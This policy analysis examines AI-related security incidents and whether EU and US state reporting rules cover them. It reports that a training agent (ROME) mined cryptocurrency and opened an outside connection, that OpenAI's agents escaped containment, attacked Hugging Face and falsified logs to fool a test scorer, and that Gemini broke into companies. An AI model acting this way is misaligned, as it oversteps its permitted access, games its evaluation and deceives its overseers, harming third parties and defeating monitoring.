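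The firm Oligo Security found hundreds of clusters that intruders had already taken over. Most were running cryptocurrency miners, which use a computer's processing power to earn digital money, or programs that let the intruders back in. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay and disclosed it on March 26, 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. The oldest intrusion Oligo found dated from September 5, 2023, so some owners had failed to notice the intruders for more than six months.

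Oligo valued the machines and computing power that might have been compromised at almost $1 billion, based on rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine. At that price, about 1,165 machines would cost $1 billion a year to rent. The estimate doesn't measure what the victims lost or the thieves earned, and Oligo is its only source.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, but Censys, in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), counted 315 affected hosts two days after the disclosure. The figures may be compatible, because one visible host can control many machines and some owners may already have blocked public access to theirs.

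Oligo and Anyscale disagreed about what kind of problem this was. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale said it considered the reported flaws bugs, not vulnerabilities. After Oligo presented evidence of attacks, Anyscale referred to "misconfigured" clusters and released a tool for checking them. It added that the clusters it hosts require a login and were not affected.

Anyscale has a reasonable case that running code isn't a flaw in a program built to do that. But many scanning tools skip disputed flaws, so a team could get a clean result for a cluster that anyone can use. An outsider who runs jobs without permission has caused an incident, whether the fault lies with the software or the owner's settings.

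The disagreement has continued after two campaigns. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the flaw's entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, still marked it as disputed. Ray has offered a login since version 2.52.0, but it was off by default. In November 2025 a security firm registered that default setting as a separate vulnerability. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that this second entry was withdrawn within a week, partly because of "the vendor's product security model".

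On August 17, 2026, CISA added a different flaw in Ray to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting, Field Effect reported. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*, gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. Upgrading to version 2.52.0 fixes that flaw, but the cluster can still accept jobs from strangers if its owner leaves the login off.

### The second campaign

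In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo reported that new attackers were exploiting the same opening in Ray, possibly since September 2024. GitLab, a site where programmers store code, removed the attackers' account on November 5 after Oligo reported it. By November 10 the attackers had moved to GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on November 17, and they opened another account within two hours.

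This was one campaign because the same group carried on the same operation across three successive accounts. The 2023 campaign was separate, since Oligo attributes it to different attackers. A victim whose cluster was open during both campaigns could have been attacked in each, but would have had only one weakness to fix.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also found rival groups shutting down each other's miners on the same clusters, so an owner who finds two miners may have had two intruders. The owner can treat them as one incident when repairing the cluster, because closing the control page stops both. Investigators still need to follow each group separately, because one may have copied files that the other never touched.

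One cluster of more than a thousand machines would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Oligo also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but an exposed server has not necessarily been hijacked, and some were decoys set up by security researchers. Oligo sells protection against this kind of attack, and no one else appears to have checked either number.

Giving mining its usual low grade could be a serious mistake on these clusters, because the intruders could see the models and data of the companies they were mining on. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. Oligo says that the attackers could have stolen such models, but does not say that they did. Until the team has checked what the intruders did, the grade should reflect what they could reach, as in the Mythos case.

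### Mining from inside

Some miners are run by customers with valid accounts. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of sites where people share AI models and applications, identified 43 applications containing mining code, 42 on Hugging Face and one on Replicate. Some ran the miner while the site was still preparing the application, so the mining used the site's computing power. The Replicate application was presented as an image enlarger, but anyone who ran it there would also pay for the mining.

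The site could treat all of these as breaches of its terms, but the person who paid for the image tool was defrauded and might never know it. The study's count of applications containing mining code doesn't show how much money any of them made.

In another case, a model in training apparently did the mining. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team trained ROME, a model designed to work as an agent, on Alibaba Cloud's servers. The cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

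The team first treated this as a conventional security incident, either misconfigured settings for outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the alert times with its records of the model's activity and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic.

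According to *Let It Flow*, the agent had used chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone control the server remotely. Neither action was part of its instructions or necessary for its tasks.

The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent was responsible, but weaker evidence of why it did this. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning but reports no experiment that tests this explanation. It also doesn't report how many chips the agent used, for how long, or whether the agent earned any money. The team is the only source for the episode.

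A single burst of alerts would have fitted an outside attack, and the team might have closed the case after tightening the firewall. The team changed its diagnosis because the alerts recurred across runs, which gave it a reason to look for something the runs had in common. It then sorted the behaviour into categories and created training examples to discourage it. Its account mentions no report to an authority, so outsiders apparently learned of the episode from the published paper.

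### Who reports when compute is rented

Cloud providers and their customers divide security under an arrangement known as shared responsibility. The provider generally protects the buildings, machines and basic services, while the customer looks after its keys, its settings and the software it installs. This division is sensible because a provider can't know which of a customer's employees should have a key. But it also lets each party truthfully report that its own part worked.

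| Party | What it can see | Why it may report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A larger bill or slower jobs | It treats the charge as a billing dispute, or finds no sign of stolen data |
| Cloud provider | Unusual use by one account, or by many at once | The key was valid and its own platform was not breached |
| Maker of the cluster software | Complaints about open clusters | It considers the problem a mistake in the customer's settings |
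| Outside researcher | Signs of the same intruder at many victims | It may not know who owns the machines, and nobody has to act on its warning |

Modal was in the cloud provider's position when OpenAI's agents took over a customer's container. The provider is often best placed to recognise a series of incidents, even when its own platform has not been breached. If the same thief takes $1,000 from each of five customers, each customer sees a small billing problem, and only the provider can see that the thefts are connected. Microsoft did this when it traced keys stolen from several companies to one group.

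The provider may not have to report the theft to an authority. Cloud providers in the European Union have reporting duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, but a theft that uses one customer's valid key may not disrupt the provider's service. The customer may have no duty to report either if it isn't in a regulated sector and has lost only computing time.

A contract could close part of this gap by requiring the provider to warn a customer within a day of suspecting that a key has been stolen, and the customer to report unexplained charges to the provider's security team as well as its billing department. The provider could then record thefts by intruder and method, including those whose charges it refunds. If a second key is stolen from the same customer, the two companies should find out how keys are leaking, since replacing the key again would not stop the leak.

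## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act requires every developer of the most powerful models on the EU market to track and document serious incidents, and to report them and possible remedies to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers must also inform national authorities where appropriate. The article's only time limit is "without undue delay", as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal.

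The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the current cut-off at more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) during training. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce it until a year later.

### The Act's definition of a serious incident

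Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

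The theft of model weights fits this definition badly. The definition concerns an AI system, usually understood as a product built around a model, and a thief can copy weight files from storage without involving any such product or causing it to malfunction. The theft itself also does not kill anyone or shut down a power station. Harm to property is the category most likely to apply, because weights are valuable and the developer has lost exclusive control of them. But the developer's own copy still works, and a court would have to decide whether copying counts as harm to property.

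The words "directly or indirectly" could make the theft reportable later. If the thief used the model to shut down a power grid, the theft would have led indirectly to the disruption. But months might have passed by then, and a report would come too late to serve as a warning.

### Commitment 9 and its deadlines

The Code of Practice deals with theft more directly. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary set of rules for showing compliance with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk.

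In Commitment 9, companies that sign the chapter promise to send an initial report within a fixed time, except in exceptional circumstances.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
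| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. It is enough for the company to "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the breach. Strictly read, this standard applies only to the link between the model and the breach. The chapter doesn't say how sure a company must be that a breach happened.

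The initial report gives the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company notes anything it doesn't yet know, and an analysis of the root cause can follow later. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, and it must keep its records for at least five years.

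Suppose a developer discovers on March 1 that someone has copied its weights. Its initial report is due by March 6. If it files that day, updates are due by April 3 and May 1. If it resolves the incident on May 10, the final report is due by July 9.

Resolving an incident means taking corrective measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" are necessary for stolen weights, which a developer can't retrieve. They also mean a developer could call the theft resolved and stop sending updates while the thief was still running the model, since Commitment 9 doesn't require the AI Office to agree that an incident is resolved.

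The chapter states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, since companies might hesitate to report early if they thought it would count against them. act legal compares this principle to EU data protection law, under which reporting a data breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

### Who has signed

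In July 2025 CSET reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code and that Meta had said it would not sign. The four supporters later signed, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories benefit because EU regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

Article 55 still binds Meta, which must report serious incidents without undue delay and show its compliance in some other way. But Meta hasn't promised to meet the five-day deadline, and it could rely on the Act's own definition of a serious incident, which doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches.

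### What counts as exfiltration

The chapter's glossary definition of exfiltration starts with "access or transfer", so it covers more than moving data out. Under the Code, an intruder who opens weight files in storage has exfiltrated them, even if they take no copy. This makes the decision to report easier for a developer whose logs show that someone opened the files but not whether they copied them.

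The definition applies less clearly when an intruder gains administrator rights over the weight store but apparently never opens a file. It requires access, and the intruder only had the ability to gain it. A cautious developer would report the incident anyway, because an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete records of that access.

The group that used Claude Mythos Preview and the distillation campaigns fall outside the definition, because they only sent prompts to running models.

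The definition covers "weights or associated assets of a model", but the glossary doesn't list the associated assets. The model's architecture is an obvious candidate. If the hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 had read a full description of a model's architecture there, OpenAI could have argued that a chat message isn't an asset under this definition.

It could also have argued that the access or transfer must be "from their secure storage", and that a messaging system isn't where such assets are kept. The bigger problem with this wording is that, read literally, it excludes weights taken from an unprotected server, so the developer with the worst security would have no duty to report. The chapter tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer that relied on the literal reading would be ignoring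 that instruction.

Finally, the access or transfer must be "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". This covers a model that copies its own weights to an outside server. It probably also covers an agent that takes the weights of a different model, although the glossary doesn't specify whether software can be an "actor".

Theft by an engineer who has permission to open the weight files is harder to classify. The glossary has a separate entry on insider threats that includes disgruntled employees, AI models with access to sensitive resources, and accidental leaks, so it would be strange to exclude the engineer. If the developer publishes the weights by accident, however, there may be no unauthorised actor until an outsider downloads them.

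### What "serious" leaves open

Neither the Act nor the Code defines what makes a cybersecurity breach serious. The chapter sets no minimum for financial loss, the number of affected machines or the number of attempts.

The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term covers. The five-day category covers serious cybersecurity breaches, "including" exfiltration and cyberattacks, so every case of exfiltration should count as serious, even a brief look at a weight file. Every cyberattack would count too, so a developer that faces constant probing might have to file reports every day.

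The requirement that the model's involvement led to the breach rules out the most absurd results. A stranger who guesses passwords on a login page doesn't involve the model, and neither do outsiders who hijack a cluster to mine cryptocurrency, unless they also open the weights stored there. An agent that attacks another company involves the model, but the chapter sets no threshold below which a developer may ignore an attack.

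The Code also conflicts with the Act. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails for any term defined in Article 3, including "serious incident". A company could therefore argue that a breach must also cause one of the Act's four harms before anyone has to report it. The five-day category would still have some effect on this reading, since the report on a breach that seriously harmed property would be due in five days instead of fifteen. But a theft of weights that caused none of the four harms might not be reportable at all.

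According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Commission takes the broader view and has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The broader view also fits the Code better, because the drafters would have had little reason to name exfiltration if most thefts didn't count. A company that signed the Code but didn't report stolen weights would have a legal argument, but a weak one to make to a regulator whose guidance contradicts it.

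### Repeated incidents and near misses

The chapter lets a company include several similar serious incidents that happen "within the reporting timelines" in its report on the first one, as long as it meets the deadlines for that one. This saves paperwork, but each incident must still be serious on its own, whereas the EU's rules for cloud providers can add together incidents that are too small to report individually.

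The chapter doesn't define "similar", and the time limit is ambiguous. Suppose a developer discovers a second theft the day after filing its initial report on the first. If the reporting timelines end with the initial report, the developer must report the second theft within five days. If they also cover later updates, the developer could wait to report it in the next update, up to 27 days away. The longer wait would be hard to justify, because a second theft may mean that the repair made after the first one failed.

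When a company reports a serious incident, it must eventually describe any patterns connected to it that the company found through post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses. A report on a successful intrusion might therefore include a string of other attempts that staff stopped just short of the weight store. If none of the attempts succeeded, Commitment 9 would not require a report on any of them.

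Even after an attempt succeeds, some earlier attempts might be left out. The glossary defines post-market monitoring as monitoring a model from its release until its retirement, which excludes near misses during training before release. It is also doubtful whether a security team's access logs count as monitoring the model.

Near misses can also reach the AI Office through the Model Report, in which a signatory explains why a model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation, and the chapter lists near misses as an example. A run of near misses could therefore prompt an update without any serious incident. However, the signatory itself judges whether its explanation still holds. It has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, then five business days to share it with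 the AI Office.

The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems, has a similar gap. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticised the draft in January 2026 for assuming that an incident involves a single agent and a single failure, when several events can build on each other. Article 73 doesn't govern reports on general-purpose models, but the Act's definition of a serious incident applies to those reports too.

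### The Hugging Face case

OpenAI learned on July 20, 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so under the Code its initial report was due by July 25. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public. OpenAI went public on July 21, so it met the deadline if its first contact included the information required in an initial report. The officials didn't say whether it did.

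The reporting period may have started much earlier. OpenAI's responders knew on June 27 that agents were moving through its internal systems, so if this was a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by July 2. If the period instead started with the discovery of the package store takeover on July 5, the report was due by July 10, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began.

A report in early July might not have prevented the attack, since the AI Office had no enforcement powers yet. But OpenAI would have had to describe the chain of events, which would have given its staff a reason to connect the late-May sightings with the later alerts. Again, whether a report was required depends on the meaning of "serious". OpenAI could argue that agents had damaged only its own research systems, while a critic could reply that the Code lists cyberattacks without requiring an outside victim.

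Lawyers also dispute whether the attack itself was reportable. Fischer and Presta note that it arguably falls outside the Act's definition because it caused none of the four harms. They cite an October article from the legal publication Lawfare, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, in which Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) instead conclude that the incident was reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

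Some facts of the case support both halves of that conclusion. OpenAI had signed the Code, which explicitly mentions cyberattacks. The agents ran on two models, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes only one as unreleased. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the European market, it would be hard to argue that the Act didn't apply. A company that hadn't signed the Code, or whose escaped agents all ran on an unreleased model, would have a better case for not reporting.

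Another possible argument for reporting is based on fundamental rights. The agents took some private data from Hugging Face, and if that included personal data, the attack might have led to a breach of European data protection duties. But reporting would then depend on which files the agents happened to find. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data.

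### Models that never leave the lab

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the duties in Article 55 begin only when a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI says the main driver of the attack was an internal research model it had never released. On the article's reading, the reporting rules did not cover that model.

The argument has support in the Act, which exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. But as MLex (2026) points out, the exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. OpenAI could say that it never intended a real-world test, but Hugging Face's servers were real, and a company shouldn't benefit from an exemption for contained research when its containment has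 failed.

The Code suggests broader coverage. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which elsewhere in the chapter includes development before release. The Code's definition of a model can also include the most advanced versions and those with few safeguards. An internal version of a released model would probably count, but an entirely new model fits the definition less clearly. Because the Code is voluntary, it can't extend the Act to models that the Act exempts.

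Under the narrow reading, an unreleased model's weights could be stolen without creating any duty to report under the Act, even though that model may be the developer's most valuable. The developer may also not have written a Model Report for it yet, so it would have no obvious way to report repeated near misses to the AI Office.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that reporting rules explicitly cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would end the argument over whether the duty to report depends on a model's release date. Lawmakers would still have to define a near miss more precisely, or developers could end up reporting every failed command.

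### The reporting template and enforcement

The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the form's fields follow the information listed in Commitment 9. The form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as act legal noted. If a company covers similar incidents in one report, an official could mistake a second theft for an update on the first, unless the company explains the difference in the text.

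Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In serious cases it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns. A formal request carries more weight because a provider can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes.

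The AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of models after release. On security, the office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin, citing Euronews, adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. "Investigating" may be too strong if it suggests a formal case. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report from November 9, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen,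 described requests for information as the first step and investigations as a further possibility.

Virkkunen also said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on November 6. It asked how many incidents had happened, which took place in Europe, which models were responsible and, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, how the companies had corrected their practices. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but these didn't give the office complete information. She added that the office had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

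Other developers have had similar incidents. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside lab's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The date of that disclosure doesn't show when Google told the AI Office, because the Code requires reports to authorities, not to the public.

Even a prompt report may leave the AI Office dependent on the developer's own account. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, so OpenAI had no duty under them to invite METR and Redwood Research to study its agents. Incidents are also difficult to count consistently, because neither the Act nor the Code has a rule for counting them. One developer could report a month of escapes by hundreds of agents as a single incident, while another could list every outside system its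 agents entered.

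## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report what they call critical safety incidents. In all three states, the category that covers stolen weights applies only if the theft causes death or bodily injury. By contrast, a developer that has signed the EU's Code promises to report stolen weights within five days, even if the theft has harmed nobody.

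Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is in force as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's cut-off. A cloud company that only stores such a model for a customer has no duty to report. The laws also cover models that have never been released, which the EU's rules arguably don't.

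### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

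New York and Illinois copied this list. New York's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act in 2026, and Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* both use California's wording for the category on weights, including the requirement of death or injury.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

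The words "single incident" make it hard to add up the damage from a series of attacks. Three unsupervised cyberattacks that each cause $400 million of damage would together exceed $1 billion, but they would meet the definition only if they counted as one incident, and none of the laws explains when several attacks count as one.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
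|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
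| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First public summary of reports | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

For Illinois, the penalties, the summary date and the exact start of the 72-hour limit come from an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois Senate Democrats' statement on the signed law, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, confirms the 72-hour limit and both recipients.

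New York and Illinois give developers less time than California to report an incident, and the period starts sooner. Under California's law, a developer that only suspects an incident could argue that it hasn't yet discovered one. In New York, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred starts the period, so continuing to investigate doesn't postpone the deadline.

California requires an initial report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to. It also doesn't have to say whether the same thing has happened before, so an official reading the report may not know that the event is a repeat.

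The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to large ones, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue. New York sets a higher maximum penalty for a company's later violations of the law, but this doesn't make repeated intrusions reportable.

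### Stolen weights without an injury

If a developer discovers on March 1, 2027 that an outsider has copied all the weights of its best model, its initial report under the EU's Code is due by March 6, but the state laws' category on weights does not yet require a report. If the outsider uses the model to help make a poison that injures someone in September, and the developer learns of the connection on September 10, a report is due in New York by September 13 and in California by September 25.

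The developer might never learn of the connection, since it can't monitor a stolen copy. Even if it did learn of it, the report would arrive six months too late to warn anyone about the theft.

All three laws set a shorter deadline of 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In California and New York, the developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the police. Read literally, this provision doesn't cover a dangerous theft of weights, though it seems designed for one. A theft becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has died or been injured. A developer that knew a terrorist group had its model and was about to use it would therefore have no duty under this provision to warn anybody.

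The developer's lawyers would also have to check the category on catastrophic risk. The laws count loss of intangible property, which could include weights, but the loss must exceed $1 billion and result from something the model itself does. A person stealing the files doesn't meet the second condition. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server might, if the weights were worth more than $1 billion and a court accepted that copying them is a loss. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count toward the threshold.

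Other parts of California's law could still apply to a theft that isn't reportable. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights, and must comply with it. If a thief got in because the company ignored its own published practices, the company could face a penalty, but the Attorney General would first have to find out about it.

California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. For this protection, the law defines critical safety incidents more widely than it does for companies' own reports, and includes a theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property. It may therefore protect an engineer who reports a theft that their employer doesn't have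 to disclose. SB 53 doesn't explain why only one of the definitions includes property.

### The version New York first passed

New York's lawmakers originally chose a lower bar. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to report "safety incidents" within 72 hours. Besides cases of actual mass harm, these included four kinds of event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of such harm:

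- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

Under this text, the theft in the example would have been reportable in early March if the model was dangerous enough for its loss to raise the risk of mass harm, which probably wouldn't be true of an outdated chatbot. The two weeks of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview could also have qualified because of what that model could do, though Anthropic might have argued that building websites was no evidence of increased risk. The distillation campaigns would have been harder to classify as reportable, because Anthropic would have had to show that they made mass harm more likely.

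Supporters used theft as one example when promoting the bill. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, a 2025 announcement from the office of the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, described the theft of a dangerous model by a malicious actor as something companies would have to disclose. Under the amended law, they would have to disclose such a theft only after an injury.

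Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Ha (2025), *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She then reached a compromise with the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores. She signed the original bill in December 2025, and lawmakers rewrote it the following year.

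Hochul's proposal, like California's law, gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only once the incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The legislators won back their 72-hour deadline and the standard of reasonable belief, but gave up their wider definition of an incident. The definition mattered more for weights, because a short deadline is of little use for an event that nobody has to report.

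New York's final RAISE Act also has lower maximum penalties than the original bill. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million, where the original bill allowed $10 million. The limit for each later violation is $3 million instead of $30 million.

The main public reason for the rewrite was consistency with California, which is a reasonable aim because a company that operates in both states can use one definition instead of two. But consistency explains why New York copied the injury requirement, not why a theft should have to cause injury to count. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul called the agreed changes "clarifications", although the rewrite removed most thefts of weights from the law.

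New York may be able to restore some of what it removed. The new office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, so it could try to require notice of any confirmed theft of weights. A developer would probably object that lawmakers had just decided against such a requirement, and a court might agree.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

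The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first prominent test of the shared definition. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI that month, concluded that the laws arguably didn't require a report. Only California's law was in force, but the result would be the same in all three states. Arnold and Llerena ruled out the three categories that depend on actual harm, since nobody had been hurt and the known financial damage was limited. The remaining category, deception by a model, has three elements.

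The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible because the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve a task, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

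The evidence for deception strengthened in August, when METR reported the falsified log entries and the agents' aim of fooling the test's scorer. OpenAI could still argue that the deception element wasn't met. It denies that the manipulation it observed reached its monitors' logs, and breaking out of a sandbox through a software flaw isn't necessarily deception.

The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena considered this condition arguably met because, as far as they knew, OpenAI had set up a test of hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The exception for evaluations is even less relevant to the agent that tried to get round its restrictions on May 8, because it was working on a spreadsheet task in a training run.

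Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest element to satisfy. Greater skill at autonomous hacking makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this attack fell far short of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property.

The laws don't specify the baseline for judging whether risk has increased, and much depends on it. OpenAI could argue that the attack revealed no new danger, because its own tests had already shown how well the models could hack. A critic could answer that the attack revealed a failure of containment, and that a skilled model is more dangerous when its developer can't contain it. The critic has the better argument here, since about 700 agents joined the attack and OpenAI didn't notice for a week. But a developer that considered only the models' hacking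 ability would have a defensible reason not to report.

If the attack was reportable, California's deadline was August 4, 15 days after OpenAI discovered its role. If OpenAI had already discovered a critical safety incident on June 27, when responders found agents moving through its network, the report was due on July 12, during the attack. Developers' reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't look up whether a company has filed one.

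More broadly, Arnold and Llerena argue that the definition requires a company to know too much. It may take a long investigation to establish whether a model was deceptive or whether the danger has grown, and governments want incident reports partly to prompt such investigations.

### Arguments for and against a lower bar

The injury requirement does have advantages. Reports take time to write, often from staff who are still trying to remove an intruder. The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Reports can also contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses that another attacker could use, which makes a state office that collects them a target.

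A low reporting threshold could also produce more reports than officials can handle. California's emergency office must review every report a developer files, and the few serious cases would be easy to miss if each failed login or refused command counted. Requiring an injury is a comparatively clear test, so companies and officials argue less about which events matter.

Perhaps the most serious concern is that a duty to report discourages companies from looking for problems. A developer that tests its models thoroughly and keeps detailed logs will find more incidents than a careless competitor, and will be worse off than that competitor if each discovery leads to a report, bad publicity and possibly a lawsuit.

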